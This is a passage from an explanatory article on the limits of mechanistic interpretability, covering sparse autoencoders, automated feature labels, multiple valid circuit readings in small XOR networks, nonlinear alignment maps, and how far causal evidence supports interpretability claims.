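Because single units mix unrelated properties, many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that they train on recorded activations. It describes each activation vector as a sum of fixed directions, called features, most of them in zero amounts. If a is the real vector, â the reconstruction and f₁, f₂ and so on the amounts of the features, training minimises

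‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises large amounts, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on what a feature means or whether the network uses it.

An autoencoder can merge two properties that the network stores separately. Suppose a layer stores "French" in the direction (1, 0) and "legal" in the direction (0, 1), so that a French contract produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two features reconstructs the activation perfectly using 1 unit of each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it perfectly but uses only 1.41 units, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If French contracts are common enough, training will favour this combined "French legal" feature.

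Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that, in general, many different sets of features can do about equally well on this objective. To separate two concepts, an autoencoder needs data in which one varies without the other, and training that uses that variation.

A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label, so researchers have a language model label them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. The description scores well if it predicts where the feature is active in new text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from transformers with random weights score about as well as those from trained ones.

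The likely reason is again that random networks preserve the words in their input. "Active on the word *bank*" can accurately describe a feature in a random network. A high score therefore shows that the description correctly states when the feature is active. Researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses the feature, as in the addition experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Many readings of one small network

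With trained networks, the problem is instead that too many explanations may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit. Most of their examples compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When the researchers interpreted each unit as a logic gate, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

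Their appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. In two of these readings, the network first computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), then outputs 1 when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. The two readings differ in which unit computes NAND and which computes NOR.

| Inputs | Reading I: unit 1 is NAND, unit 2 is NOR | Reading II: unit 1 is NOR, unit 2 is NAND | Output |
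|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both readings fit because they divide the same activations at different points. For unit 1, reading I counts anything above −0.003 as a 1, and reading II counts anything above 0.321. The unit's activation must therefore be above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between the two thresholds when one input is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. Unit 2 follows the same pattern with other thresholds. A third account is therefore that both units roughly record how many inputs are 1. Readings I and II each ignore one of the differences that the units record.

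To test readings I and II against each other with a patch, one could run the network on inputs 0 and 0 but replace unit 1's activation with its value from inputs 0 and 1. Under reading I, NAND and NOR both stay 1, so the output stays 0. Under reading II, NAND stays 1 but NOR changes to 0, so the output becomes 1. At most one of the readings can be right about this patch. Méloux and colleagues had checked the readings only against activations from ordinary inputs, which don't distinguish between them.

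Some of the 24 readings hardly differ. In one, a later unit computes "NAND or NOR", and in another it copies NAND. NOR is 1 only when NAND is also 1, so the unit always gives the same result on real inputs either way. In both readings, the output also ignores that unit. The large totals therefore include many near-duplicates.

The researchers also used patching, which ruled out many candidate explanations. In the network with the 24 readings, they tried 56 ways of writing XOR as a logical formula, and only four passed every patch in at least one location. But patching rarely left a single explanation. When Méloux and colleagues increased the networks from two to five units per hidden layer, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of ways to place an algorithm in the network and pass every patch rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks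 had exactly one such placement.

Larger networks have more spare capacity, so they can do the same job in more ways. Giving a network more to do reduces that capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell as they went from one gate to four, though not clearly after that. A language model has a lot to do, which might make its mechanisms easier to identify than those of an XOR network with spare units. But it is also far larger, and nobody can enumerate its circuits. In a mid-sized network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, which alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

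### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The researchers in both patching studies had to decide where in the network each quantity might be. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when researchers can look for a quantity anywhere in the network, encoded in any form. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, then patch some of those coordinates and translate the result back. The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged, a linear one rotates them, and a nonlinear one can rearrange them in almost any way.

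Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, for patches taken from real inputs. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every possible output can be produced by some pattern of activations in each layer.
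- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the proof makes the map do all the computation that the network was supposed to do, by using it as a huge lookup table. Since each input produces distinct activations, the map can identify the input from them and work out any quantity the algorithm needs. Because every output is reachable from every layer, the map can then translate each patched combination into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

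The adding network whose hidden units each held a third of the total shows why the assumption about distinct activations matters. Its activations are the same for (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), although x + y is 3 in one case and 5 in the other, so no map, however complicated, can recover x + y from them. But real networks may rarely lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues showed that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding. They also tried 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

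A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so the researchers also trained small reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps for language models of the Pythia family. They used sentences such as "Ann and Bob were at the shop. Bob gave a book to", which should end with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving was named first or second. Patching in this variable's value from a sentence where the person named first is giving should change the answer to "Bob".

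The nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. During training, a map's accuracy often stayed low for a long time and then jumped, as it did in the networks that learned to add. This suggests that the map was learning the task itself.

### Simpler maps and new inputs

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. On the model with 410 million weights, linear maps did well only once the model had learned the task, while a large enough nonlinear map did well at every stage of training. Linear maps also distinguished the two planted algorithms, but with nonlinear maps the difference almost disappeared.

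Restricting the map to linear functions works if the network stores the relevant quantities linearly, but a researcher may not know whether it does. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some features nonlinearly. They are inclined to trust the linear results here but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

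Another remedy is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues had kept sentences for testing, but the names in them also appeared in training. When they used entirely different names, the results for the model with 410 million weights changed:

| Model and map | Same names in training and testing | New names in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, nonlinear map | Perfect | Failed |
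| Trained, nonlinear map | Perfect | Perfect |
| Trained, linear map | Nearly perfect | Fairly high |

The map for the random model had apparently learned to handle particular names. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because it distinguishes a trained network from a random one without assuming anything about how the network stores information.

New inputs of the same kind can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned a general way to imitate the wrong algorithm. In another task, nonlinear maps scored over 80 per cent on random networks even with inputs they had never seen. In the planted networks, nonlinear maps made both algorithms look right on new inputs. The new names worked because they differed from the old ones in a way that affected the map.

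### Rivals and simplicity

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against meaningful alternatives as well as random networks. For example, the clock formula fitted a pizza network fairly well, and no comparison with random weights would have exposed the mistake. The weakness is that someone has to think of the alternatives. A computer can list them all for an XOR network, but no one can list every possible explanation of what a language model says about France.

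If several accounts survive, perhaps we should prefer the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes simplicity among the virtues of a good explanation, along with others from the philosophy of science, such as unifying different findings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity.

The two readings of the XOR circuit show one limit of this idea. Neither is simpler, because they are mirror images, but a single patch can distinguish them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues ask why we should dismiss a completely different account because it involves one more unit. They report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

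Simplicity is more useful against Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps. The algorithm for "Ann" and "Bob" has a single internal variable, but the account of the random network also needs a map, which is itself a trained neural network. If the map counts as part of the explanation, the account is far from simple. Some researchers who use probes already measure the length of a description this way. But they still have to choose how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never settled this.

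### When two accounts are the same

Some disagreements between accounts may not matter. Méloux, Portet and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it.

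Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. It then asks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Each round makes this comparison once for each network, and s is the number of times in n rounds that a network's own variant is at least as close. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If both networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so on average s/n is 1 and the score is 1. If they use different algorithms, a network's own variant should always be closer, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

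Sun and Toneva checked this on planted algorithms. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 transformers for each program, using the technique behind InterpBench. Scores were high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method thus detected the partial similarity between sorting programs without being given that information.

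This method could help with disputes such as whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. But the variants keep the network's circuit and change only the rest of the network, so the method needs a correct circuit to start from. If a network has 85 perfect circuits, the result may depend on which one the researcher picked. The method also measures similarity with linear transformations, so the doubt about how networks store information applies to it too.

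Some researchers accept several accounts of a network as long as each lets them predict and control it, which is reasonable when the goal is control. But someone who wants to know whether the network reasons as people do needs to know which account is true, because two accounts can agree on every test so far and still suggest different things about people.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

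Joshi and colleagues think that researchers should claim only what their kind of evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, and illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusing? | A probe | One can predict refusals from this layer |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Patches over many prompts | Intervening here affects refusals under the conditions tested |
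| Would this particular harmful answer have been a refusal if the activations had been different? | A comparison for the same prompt, with a model of what else stays fixed | The change would have caused a refusal in this case |

None of this evidence shows that the activations are *the* mechanism of refusal. If a patch makes the model refuse, the patched part is enough to cause a refusal under those conditions, but the model may have other ways of refusing that don't need it. To test for those, researchers also have to disable the part and see whether refusals stop.

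The third kind of question is easier to answer for a network than for a patient, because researchers can rerun the network on the same prompt, while a patient can't go back and skip a treatment. It is still difficult to show that the changed activation represents refusal and not something that usually accompanies it, such as the topic of weapons.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They often found patching results described with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". The estimate of half depends on how one reads such words, since a specialist may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works. The researchers call this a pilot study and attribute the gaps between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

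In the XOR network, 85 different circuits pass the test for computing XOR without help from the rest of the network. Passing is therefore evidence that a circuit can compute XOR alone, but not that the network computes XOR that way.
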